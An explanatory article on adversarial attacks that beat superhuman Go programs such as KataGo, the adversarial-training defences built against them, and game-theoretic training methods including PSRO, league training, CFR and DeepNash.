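The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but Wang and colleagues also tested it against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the best human players would struggle to win even 1%. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its opponent's.

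KataGo's developer, David Wu, checked test positions by hand and reported the results in *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged ring-shaped groups. The adversary's low win rates therefore probably result more from its close fit to KataGo than from the other programs' resistance.

Pelrine's own games support this. After studying the adversary's game records, he played without computer help and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. *Human games*, the project's page on these matches, also lists 14 wins in 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on a popular Go server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He even won after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which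 a top professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Go players on the Online Go Server's forum worked out the method from published games. In the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one of them reported winning without help from a trained adversary against a KataGo program that searched about 50 positions per move. At that setting, KataGo is a little below superhuman strength. People can learn the attack because it is a general plan they can adapt during a game. A fixed sequence of moves would fail as soon as the program answered differently.

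### Why the adversary can beat KataGo and lose to beginners

Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The team let the public play the cyclic adversary online for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally, and amateurs beat the adversary. As in rock-paper-scissors, no ranking from strongest to weakest can predict all three results. This cycle includes a program far above human level, even though some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players improve, so that among very strong programs the better one would reliably win.

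The cycle also shows that the new training method did not produce a better Go player with less computation, since a better player would not lose to novices.

The games against people were an imperfect test, because the adversary's search predicted that its human opponents would move like KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed much. Their adversaries often did badly even against other versions of KataGo. The passing adversary, for example, became so specialised during training that its win rate against an older KataGo network fell to around 22%.

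### Did the attack exploit the scoring rule?

When the researchers published the passing attack in 2022, many Go players were unimpressed. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one wrote that the adversary had beaten the ruleset, not KataGo, and that any human would have awarded KataGo the game. A commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, another LessWrong discussion, thought KataGo deserved praise for playing the way its human users would want.

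Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its network receives the current rules as an input, and this version of Tromp-Taylor was at least as common in training as any other ruleset. They had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early for human opponents' convenience. A little search stops the mistake, which would be odd if KataGo were playing correctly by different rules. One critic in the LessWrong discussion withdrew the objection after going through the rules.

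Another commenter accepted all this but saw no real problem, because KataGo's network suggests moves for the search to check and people rarely run it with so few visits. The commenter added that training the network to handle such contrived positions might make it worse at ordinary ones. This is a good reason to regard the passing attack as minor, but it doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, which works even when KataGo uses many visits and wins by capturing stones. The forum player who copied the cyclic attack won under Japanese rules, which people use in ordinary games.

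The patch against passing does not appear to explain the later losses, because the cyclic adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits with the patch removed and 95.7% with it in place. The patch did create a separate weakness. It sometimes forced KataGo to make a harmful move when it should have passed, and one experimental adversary learned to exploit this.

### Does it matter that KataGo was not built to resist attack?

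KataGo is mainly used for practice and game analysis, and *Adversarial policies in Go* acknowledges that nobody had designed Go programs with robustness in mind. KataGo's defeat is therefore no evidence that a robust Go program is impossible, but it does show that great playing strength was not enough to make KataGo robust.

Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses. However, a former moderator of the Online Go Server recalled a cheat who had found a way to make another program pass too soon and had used it from several accounts. The cyclic weakness was harder to find by accident because large, vulnerable rings rarely occur in normal games.

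Some specialists in systems of interacting agents complained instead that textbooks already explain why self-play can leave a player exploitable. The researchers answered that most of the machine-learning experts they had consulted expected the attack to fail. Theory had shown that weaknesses could exist, but not that anyone could find one in a program this strong with the computation available.

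### How much access and computation did the attack need?

The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games against copies of KataGo that never changed. In *Go has been un-solved*, a commenter compared this to practising millions of times against a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and doubted that a win prepared this way would really belong to the player. The post's author replied that a player can memorise only general tactics and insights from a computer, and still has to learn them and work out how to apply them. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any flaw a generally weak player could exploit.

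For security, whether attackers can get this much access matters more than who deserves credit for a win. They can get it for any program they can download and run. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a model after testing it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults, but this gives attackers a fixed target. The operator of a private system could limit how often each user plays, or keep changing the system. But limits on play would not have stopped Pelrine, who learned the method from games against KataGo and then used it on Leela Zero. This route requires a public program with the same weakness as the private one.

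The amount of computation used for the cyclic attack is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues measured computation in days of work by one V100, a graphics processor common in machine learning, and estimated that training KataGo took at least 15,881 of these days.

| Computation spent on the cyclic adversary, V100 days | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits |
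|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

This is good evidence of a special weakness by the standard of training-compute robustness. The attack still took a lot of computation, equivalent to about six years (2,223 days) on one processor. An early version of KataGo had needed only 513 V100 days to become stronger than ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Training a novice-level player that could beat the latest KataGo therefore took over four times as much computation as training a superhuman player a few years earlier.

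Much of the computation used to train the adversary went into KataGo's own search. The adversary trained on fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had, but late in training KataGo was examining up to 131,072 positions before each move. Once the researchers had found the attack, Pelrine needed only the game records and some practice to use it.

Repeating the attack takes few resources, but it is doubtful that discovering it took so few. The 14% figure also doesn't show whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending, because it compares the attack with the computation used to make KataGo good at Go. Nobody had worked on defending KataGo against the cyclic attack until December 2022, when Wu began adding ring-shaped groups to its training games.

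## What happened when Go programs were trained to resist

Wu defended KataGo by starting some of its self-play games in the middle of a cyclic attack. At first, about 0.08% of games began from hand-written positions with the trap already partly built. KataGo played both sides from there and learned from the result as usual. As online players found other dangerous rings, Wu added those too, and the share of such games rose to a few tenths of a percent.

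Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own. One of theirs trained attacker and victim in alternating rounds, and the other used a different type of neural network from KataGo's. New adversaries beat all three defences, though the first defence and the alternating training made attacks harder.

### Practice from attack positions

*Early adversarial training*, a page on the Go research project's website, describes tests of a KataGo network from May 2023, after five months of this practice. Playing without search, the network beat the original cyclic adversary in 94% of 2,000 games. The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary by training it further against the new network. The adversary then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but it now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

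Later networks had three to five times as much practice from attack positions, and the researchers trained new adversaries against them too. The last column below gives each adversary's total training computation as a share of KataGo's.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of KataGo's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
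| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Second fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Second fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The first row lists the attack's compute as 10% of KataGo's training compute, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 14% for the same adversary. The figures differ because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's training at 21,681 V100 days instead of 15,881.

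To look for a new kind of attack, the researchers started from a copy of the original adversary saved before it had learned to capture rings. In the resulting gift attack, which does not involve rings, the adversary gets KataGo to play a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo cannot immediately capture one stone back, because that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the delay to save a group that should have died.

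*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes one such game. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 344 the same offer brought a large dead group back to life, and at move 366 the same thing happened on the other side of the board, which lost KataGo the game. KataGo had trained under the rule against repetition, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. A person would avoid the problem by not offering the stones.

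The researchers had to intervene during training to find this attack. Partway through, the adversary was using repeated captures to prolong many games to a 900-move limit, when the computer scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that it was learning to stall in positions that would score well early but lose if played out. They began counting these games as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%, and then as worse than any ordinary loss, which cut it to zero.

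In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the second fine-tuned cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. The researchers responded by fine-tuning an older cyclic adversary for another 293 V100 days. This "big" adversary builds a longer and larger ring, and it was still improving when they stopped training it.

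The rise from 27% to 56% at 65,536 visits doesn't mean that KataGo's defences had got worse. The big adversary also beat the December network more often than the earlier adversary had, winning 35% of games at that setting despite much less fine-tuning. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversary had settled by chance on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve, so some of the difference between the two networks' results comes from luck in the attacker's training.

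Pelrine copied all three new attacks by hand. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512. The second fine-tuned cyclic attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. But the big cyclic attack worked on his third attempt, against the December network at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions depend on somebody recognising an attack and describing it. Tseng and colleagues wanted a method that needed no knowledge of Go, so they had the victim play directly against the adversary. They began with the undefended KataGo of 2022 and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

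1. Freeze the adversary and train the victim until its win rate stops rising. The victim plays 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the victim and fine-tune the adversary until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or the computing budget runs out.

The self-play games preserve KataGo's general skill. In preliminary trials, victims that trained on too little self-play often became weaker at ordinary Go, while those that trained on too much learned the defence more slowly.

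Each victim, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played badly apart from its attack. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 V100 GPU-days, and the researchers trained it for another 47 in the hope of reaching 100%, without success. The victims retained what they had learned, and the final one beat every adversary from the earlier rounds.

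The adversary trained in the ninth round still won 59% of games against the final victim when the victim used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. The adversary had trained only against victims using 512 visits or fewer.

All nine adversaries captured rings. They differed mainly in the group of stones inside the ring, which was very large in the second round, small in the middle rounds and a compact diamond in the last. A human player can defend against all of these attacks in the same way, but the victims had to learn to handle them more or less one at a time.

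The ninth adversary beat the victims from rounds 5, 6 and 8, even when they used deep search. The adversaries trained in those rounds had done poorly against the same victims at 16 visits or more, probably because they got stuck on weak versions of the attack. Two of them also had fairly short training runs. If the experiment had stopped after round 6, researchers might have reported that the Go program was robust.

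An outside attacker would not have the victims and adversaries from the intermediate rounds, so the researchers also trained two adversaries without them. One gets KataGo to build its ring out of pairs of stones with a gap between them, normally a very secure shape, and wins by threatening to split a pair. It used less than 5% as much computation as the final victim and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other passes for its first few turns. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on this defence, this adversary's win rate fell from 91.5% to 5% over the same range.

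These adversaries used 600 visits per move, so they might have beaten a victim limited to 512 by searching more. To check, the researchers reduced the adversaries' search. With 64 visits, these two and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games against their victims, and with no search they won between 13% and 29%.

The drop to 4% is a gain for a defender who can run more search, but it doesn't prove that the program is safe at 4,096 visits. The original cyclic adversary learned to beat a deeply searching KataGo only late in its training, and the researchers could not tell whether more training would have produced a similar jump here. The ninth-round adversary shows that the program still had weaknesses an attacker could find.

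### A different kind of network

Several superhuman Go programs share the cyclic weakness, and most or all of them use convolutional neural networks. These networks process each point on the board together with its neighbours, so information needs many layers to cross the board. Wu had suggested this might lead a network to judge groups by a local method that fails on large rings. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets every part of the board influence every other part within a single layer.

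Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of neural network designed for images. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days, and they estimate that the program is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, who gained an early lead through a notoriously complicated opening pattern. Li agreed to avoid the pattern in the rematch and lost.

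The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack, which he found the easiest of his attacks on the defended programs. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on the experiment, includes the game.

The researchers also built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board, which should be easier for a network to take in as a whole. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate correctly fell to 2%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

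The 78% win rate is weaker evidence than the other results that an attack can succeed with little computation. Counting its original training, the adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer. The fine-tuning alone took 409 V100 days, about three quarters as much as the transformer's training. The experiment does show that convolution isn't the only possible cause of the weakness. It doesn't settle whether a much deeper transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues mention work by another team in which a hybrid of the two designs was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

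They also tracked the transformer and a small convolutional network through training, and both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. The transformer reached a higher playing strength before the weakness appeared, so it may be slightly more robust at a given level of skill. The rise in vulnerability may not show that scale helps attackers, because it was measured against a single adversary that had learned to trap strong KataGo networks. A weak program may escape the trap only because it never plays the moves the trap requires.

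### What the defences gained

The gain from training was clearest when KataGo searched deeply. The undefended version lost 82% of its games to the original cyclic adversary even with a million visits per move. The final version from the nine rounds of training lost 42% with about a fifteenth as many visits, and it took an adversary with more than three times as much training as the original to achieve that.

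Attacks also took more computation to find, at least by one comparison. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training an adversary up to victims with 1,024 visits would have taken 238 V100 days in the first round with efficient settings. In the ninth round, reaching victims with only 512 visits took 1,005 days. They changed several training settings in between, so the two runs are not strictly comparable. The defence showed no such gain when the victim searched less. After 500 days, the adversary that attacked paired stones was winning more than 60% of games against the final victim at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

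The training also gave some protection against unfamiliar attacks. Over the first four rounds, the victims got steadily better at resisting the second fine-tuned cyclic adversary, which they had not trained against, but then they stopped improving. The ninth-round adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had not trained against either, so the two defences shared some weaknesses.

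The nine rounds made the program slightly weaker at ordinary play. The final victim was 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and lost about two thirds of the games between them. It remained far stronger than any human. The researchers had simplified KataGo's usual training in several ways, which may explain some of the drop in strength.

### Two ways of counting the cost

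Whether attacking or defending appears to take less computation depends on what is counted. The final adversary used 26% as much computation as the victim it beat, but across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. The breakdown below, in V100 days, shows why both figures are correct.

| What the computation paid for | Final victim | Final adversary |
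|---|---|---|
| KataGo's original self-play | 21,681 | – |
| Nine rounds of defence | 282 | – |
| Original cyclic adversary | 2,223 | 2,223 |
| Adversaries from rounds 1 to 8 | 4,109 | 4,109 |
| Adversary from round 9 | – | 1,005 |
| Total (with rounding) | 28,296 | 7,337 |

The 26% figure is the adversary's total divided by the victim's. About three quarters of the victim's total is the self-play that made KataGo good at Go, most of which took place before anyone knew of the cyclic attack. The other figure is the 5,114 days of attack training in the nine rounds divided by the 282 days of defence training, and it excludes that self-play and the original adversary. It would be a little lower without the 420 days that the researchers think they wasted in the fourth round by choosing practice opponents poorly.

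A round of defence takes little compute because the attack already exists. The victim faces it in game after game and gets a clear signal when it responds correctly. The adversary has to find the next successful attack by trial and error, and each game it plays takes a lot of compute because the victim uses search to choose its moves.

KataGo's official training shows a similar imbalance. KataGo trained for about 18,400 V100 days between its last network without practice against attacks and its network of May 2024. Even if half a percent of that went on games from attack positions, the practice took only about 90 V100 days. Fine-tuning the four adversaries that beat the defended networks took about 4,200 V100 days. This rough comparison leaves out the human work of finding and writing down positions, which may have been the larger part of Wu's effort.

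But a patch takes little compute only when the defender has already seen the attack. In the nine-round experiment, the researchers had to produce the attacks themselves, so the compute used to train those adversaries is counted in the victim's column. Excluding KataGo's original self-play, that column comes to about 6,600 days of compute, 96% of which went to producing attacks to train against. The ninth adversary then needed only 1,005 more days, so by this count attacking took much less compute than defending.

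Even this comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because the ninth adversary began as a copy of the eighth, which only the defender had. An outsider could have trained the adversary that threatened paired stones, which took 1,401 days in all, but it failed against deep search. The experiments show that attackers clearly need less compute than defenders when the defended program searches little. Nobody has yet shown that an outsider can beat the final victim with little compute when that program searches deeply.

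The compute a defender needs depends mostly on how many kinds of ring each patch protects against. The average round took about 31 days of compute for the defence and 568 for the attack. Suppose there were a thousand kinds of ring, each needing its own round. The patches would take 31,000 days, somewhat more than KataGo's original training, while finding the attacks would take 568,000, or 26 times the original training. If each patch protected against a hundred kinds, ten rounds would be enough. In these experiments the protection did not generalise far, and an attacker needs only one kind that the defender has missed.

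Tseng and colleagues still see some hope because patches require few resources. Training against enough attacks might make a program fully robust, but the obstacle is the time needed to produce them. Faster ways to produce attacks would therefore help the defender, provided the defender uses them first. The researchers also suggest updating the victim while an adversary is still learning to beat it.

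### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have continued to train it on positions it misjudges, and evidently did not regard the problem as solved. *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions, warns that a network from late 2024 may lack fixes for blind spots because that work was continuing through 2025. It also says, in notes on a small network posted in April 2025, that Go networks in general are already weak in fights involving very large groups.

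Some of the training positions come from players. In *Go Lives* (2026), Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse, who described an online forum where people report positions that KataGo misreads, usually very complicated fights over whether a group will survive. The developers like to use these for training. In effect, the players are continually searching for attacks without meaning to, and they can find only what turns up in their games and analysis.

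KataGo's networks have since changed a great deal. Tseng and colleagues stopped at the May 2024 network, the last of its size. They did not attack the larger series that KataGo began releasing that month because their modified software did not support it. KataGo released more large networks in March and April 2026, according to its news log. In July it added support for transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and in late August its self-play began switching to them.

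No published study appears to have trained a new adversary against any of these newer networks. The vision transformer's defeat is a reason to doubt that the change of design alone will remove the cyclic weakness. But that program had only 563 V100 days of training and no practice from attack positions, so its defeat is weak evidence of how much effort an attack on KataGo's transformers would need.

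In a prominent 2026 exhibition match, Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. By Morse's account, Shin won the second game with the help of a long opening sequence he had memorised from KataGo's analysis, and the third by playing accurately. Morse thinks KataGo was also less aggressive than it should have been, because some of its settings for handicap games had been turned down. Shin used great skill to protect an advantage, unlike the adversaries, which start level and play badly.

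KataGo's published ratings cannot settle whether the new networks are robust either, because they come entirely from games between KataGo networks.

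## Why self-play leaves gaps, and training methods meant to close them

KataGo learns mainly from games between KataGo networks, so it practises the positions that its own style of play produces. If that style never leads to a certain kind of position, further training can make the program stronger elsewhere without improving its play there.

In principle, self-play should correct such gaps, because each copy benefits from the other's mistakes. But both copies use the same network, so if it wrongly treats a ring of stones as safe, the copy that owns the ring won't defend it and the other won't attack it. Training leaves the error in place because it puts neither copy at a disadvantage. Tseng and colleagues think this is likely. Playing an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may discourage exploration, and the program may settle on a method of judging groups that fails only on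 rings.

Occasional random moves do not solve the problem. Suppose a dangerous ring requires ten moves, each of which the program would make only 5% of the time. If those choices are independent, all ten occur in about one game in ten trillion, but KataGo trained on only tens of millions of games.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an agent's skill can depend on the partner it trained with. They repeated the same training several times, each time with a new pair of agents, and then paired agents from different runs. In laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam of light, the pair's combined score fell by 34% on a small map and by 72% on a larger one. In an apple-collecting game, where agents have little reason to respond to each other, it fell by 0.3%. The combined score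 doesn't show which agent did worse after the swap, so it measures dependence on the partner and not exploitability.

### The KataGo developer's explanation

David Wu attributes the cyclic weakness to the enormous variety of rings. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected. It may enclose a big area of secure space, a small one or none. The stones inside may be dead, alive or undecided, and the ring may be racing to capture another group outside it. Each group can have a different number of empty points beside it. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give 59,049 combinations.

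Fights between ordinary large groups are just as varied, and some are hard even for professionals. But self-play produces those fights constantly, so the network learns to handle most of them. It seldom produces rings, and by Wu's account too little of the skill learned in ordinary fights carries over to them. The program therefore has many separate flaws, some of them in positions that people find simple. An adversary finds one or two by chance, starts winning, and gets no further reward for finding the rest.

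This fits KataGo's piecemeal learning during the nine rounds of attack and defence. But the variety of rings cannot be the whole explanation, because a person needs only one method to judge them all. The network seems to lack such a general method, and a few examples of each variety have not produced one.

Wu explains the gift attack differently. The exact form of the rule against repeating a position matters in only a tiny fraction of positions. The shape in which KataGo gives away two stones occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. It also occurs in self-play, but hardly ever in the one situation where the rule matters. When Wu changed the repetition rule in positions with this shape, the network's predictions stayed the same, so it had apparently learned that the shape is safe without learning the exception.

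One commentator suggested instead that the attacks work by delay. The adversary sets up a loss too far ahead for the network to notice, and the search, which the network guides, hardly examines the moves that would reveal it. Wu rejects this explanation for the gift attack because the loss follows within two or three moves, which is also why a modest amount of search fixes it more easily. Delay does seem to matter for rings, since the original adversary began to beat a KataGo that searched deeply only after learning to set its traps earlier. Delay explains why search fails to correct the network's errors about rings, but not why the network makes them.

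The vision transformer's defeat counts against the same commentator's suspicion that convolutional networks were the cause. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is either this style of self-play or deep learning more generally. Another team tested a hybrid network that had learned by imitating recorded games instead of playing itself, and it was still vulnerable to rings. Recorded games presumably contain few rings too, so a shortage of examples would explain both results. Self-play would then be one of several ways to produce that shortage.

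### Cycling, and how averaging repairs it

Self-play can also go wrong even when the needed experience is plentiful. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always switches to the best response to its own latest strategy. It will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, and however long it trains, its current strategy will be as exploitable as possible. Neural networks usually change more gradually, but Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the networks' learning in such games generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically unless something steadies it.

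Fictitious play, a method from 1951, computes the best response to the average of all past strategies instead of to the latest strategy. In the table, both learners start with rock. When two replies are equally good, fictitious play switches to the new one.

| Round | Reply to latest strategy | Its exploitability | Reply in fictitious play | Average so far (rock / paper / scissors) | Exploitability of average |
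|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | Rock | 100% / 0% / 0% | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | Paper | 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 33% / 67% / 0% | 0.33 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | Scissors | 25% / 50% / 25% | 0.25 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 | Scissors | 17% / 33% / 50% | 0.17 |
| 10 | Rock | 1 | Paper | 40% / 30% / 30% | 0.10 |

Only the average becomes less exploitable, while each individual reply remains as exploitable as before. To play the average, an agent picks one of its past strategies at random before each game. In two-player zero-sum games, the average's exploitability is guaranteed to approach zero if every reply is a true best response. But in a large game, each reply takes a full training run, and the method may need very many replies.

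Averaging is most useful where players must be unpredictable, as in poker. Go has a perfect strategy that needs no randomness, so cycling is a less natural explanation for its gaps. Averaging over KataGo's older networks would probably not help with rings, since those networks presumably built rings just as rarely. The opponents have to include some trained to target KataGo's weaknesses.

### Response oracles

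Lanctot and colleagues proposed a method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which collects such opponents systematically. An "oracle" here is anything that supplies a best response, and in practice it is a reinforcement-learning run. The method starts with one strategy and repeats three steps:

1. Play every strategy in the population against every other, and record the average scores in a table.
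2. Treat the table as a small game and calculate an equilibrium mixture, one that no strategy in the population can beat.
3. Train a new strategy against that mixture and add it to the population.

The following invented example is based on Go. "Ordinary" is a strong program that mishandles rings, and "Ring" is a weak adversary that exploits this. "Amateur" plays at the level of a human amateur, and "Guarded" is a strong program that can defend its rings. Each cell gives the average score of the strategy on the left, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

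| | Ordinary | Ring | Amateur | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Amateur | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Guarded | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At first the table contains only the top left cell. Training against Ordinary produces Ring, which adds a second row and column. Ring is the best choice in this two-by-two game, so the next run trains against Ring alone. Suppose that run finds Amateur play, which is enough to beat Ring. The three strategies now form a game of rock-paper-scissors, and the equilibrium mixture plays each a third of the time. Guarded scores (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67 against that mixture, so a good training run would produce it or something like it. Once Guarded joins the table, no strategy in the table beats it, and the next run searches for a new attack on it.

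An arms race that trained only against the latest opponent could have gone wrong at the third strategy, because Amateur beats Ring but can no longer play strong Go. The mixture prevents this by keeping Ordinary among the opponents.

When each best response is exact, this procedure is the older double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, it must first add every possible strategy. The guarantee is weaker when the responses are learned. According to *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022), training them takes a great deal of data and may not find a good response, especially in complex tasks. The guarantees also do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games, according to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019).

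Filling in the table takes a lot of computation, since 100 strategies per side make 10,000 pairings, and each pairing needs enough games for a reliable average. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the part of the method that uses the most computation.

Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO and a faster approximation that trains a fixed number of strategies in parallel. In laser tag, the approximation cut the loss caused by swapping partners from 34% to 5.5% on the small map and from 72% to 15% on the larger one. In Leduc hold'em, both versions at first became less exploitable more quickly than fictitious play with neural networks, but they then levelled off, and fictitious play ended up less exploitable. The researchers suspect this is because their method chooses among whole strategies at the start of a game, while good poker requires precise randomisation at each decision.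 Their agents did win more from weak opponents than fictitious play did.

### Leagues and exploiter agents

AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, learned in a league that resembles PSRO with many training runs in parallel. Its main agents played against themselves and against frozen copies of every agent in the league, and they played more often against opponents that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses. Some targeted the current main agents and others targeted the whole league. Like the adversaries in Go, an exploiter could win with a strategy that would fail against most players, and the main agents then had to learn to counter it.

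No one has proved that league training converges in the form AlphaStar used. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe training against past versions and the other additions in such systems as helpful tricks that lack theoretical foundations, are hard to tune and do not transfer easily to new games. AlphaStar's victories over top players also do not show how exploitable it is, for the same reason that KataGo's victories did not.

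*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) used similar training in poker for a different purpose. It combined a league of strong past versions with a second pool of older versions and a set of deliberately flawed players. In Leduc hold'em, the resulting agent won about 1 big blind per hand from flawed opponents, twice as much as an agent trained in the league alone, and it did not lose ground against equilibrium play. The equilibrium result is weak evidence of robustness, because in rock-paper-scissors even a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium opponent.

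### Minimising regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, needs no population of opponents. Regret is how much more a player would have scored with a different action. If a player chooses rock and the opponent chooses paper, the player scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under a simple rule, the player chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret, so the player next picks paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds.

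A player's total regret after T rounds is the score they would have got by playing the best single action every round, minus the score they actually got. Good rules keep total regret below k√T for some constant k, so average regret is at most k/√T. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' average regrets add up to the NashConv of their average strategies. Exploitability therefore falls towards zero, but reducing this bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

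CFR applies the rule separately at every decision point in a game like poker, weighting each result by how likely the other players and the cards are to lead there. It addresses the coverage problem directly because it updates the strategy even in situations that players would rarely reach. However, it needs a table with an entry for every decision point. That is feasible for two-player hold'em with fixed bets, but Perolat and colleagues explain that it cannot scale to a game as large as Stratego, and the same applies to Go.

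Researchers have replaced the table with neural networks, but the program again learns from a sample of games. One approach corrects for rare situations by giving them large weights, which makes the training signal very noisy in long games. The proof for the table does not show that such a network has learned the right answer in every situation.

### Regularised learning

DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues built to play the board game Stratego, uses self-play with a change to the rewards that stops it from cycling. Stratego players begin by secretly arranging 40 pieces, so each faces about 10^66 possible arrangements, too many for tables or the search methods used in poker.

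The method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, keeps a reference strategy and repeats three steps. First, it changes the player's reward for an action a, when the opponent chooses b, to

reward(a, b) − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(σ(b) / σ_ref(b))

where π and σ are the current strategies of the player and the opponent, π_ref and σ_ref are their reference strategies, and η sets the strength of the effect. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and gains when the opponent does so. Next, the two strategies learn in this modified game, where the penalty makes them settle at a single point instead of circling. Finally, that point becomes the new reference.

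Matching pennies shows the result in a game where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Perfect play is half heads and half tails. Perolat and colleagues started both players' references at 99.9% heads, with η = 0.2. The first settling point was 89.6% heads for the player who wants a match and 26.3% for the other. Solving the same equations again gives about 47% and 39% in the second round, and 48% and 50% in the third.

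For games small enough to calculate exactly, the method's sequence of settling points provably converges to an equilibrium. Unlike in fictitious play and CFR, the latest strategy itself converges, so there is no average to store. For a neural network in a huge game, the proof is only a reason to expect good results. Perolat and colleagues could not check their results in Stratego by measuring exploitability, because computing a best response in that game is intractable.

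DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people and at least 97% of games against each of eight other programs. During development, though, its network gave even terrible moves a small probability, so an opponent could keep making waiting moves until DeepNash blundered. The researchers trained it further with the smallest probabilities set to zero and added checks during play for obvious mistakes. A former world champion on the team also looked for weaknesses in successive versions.

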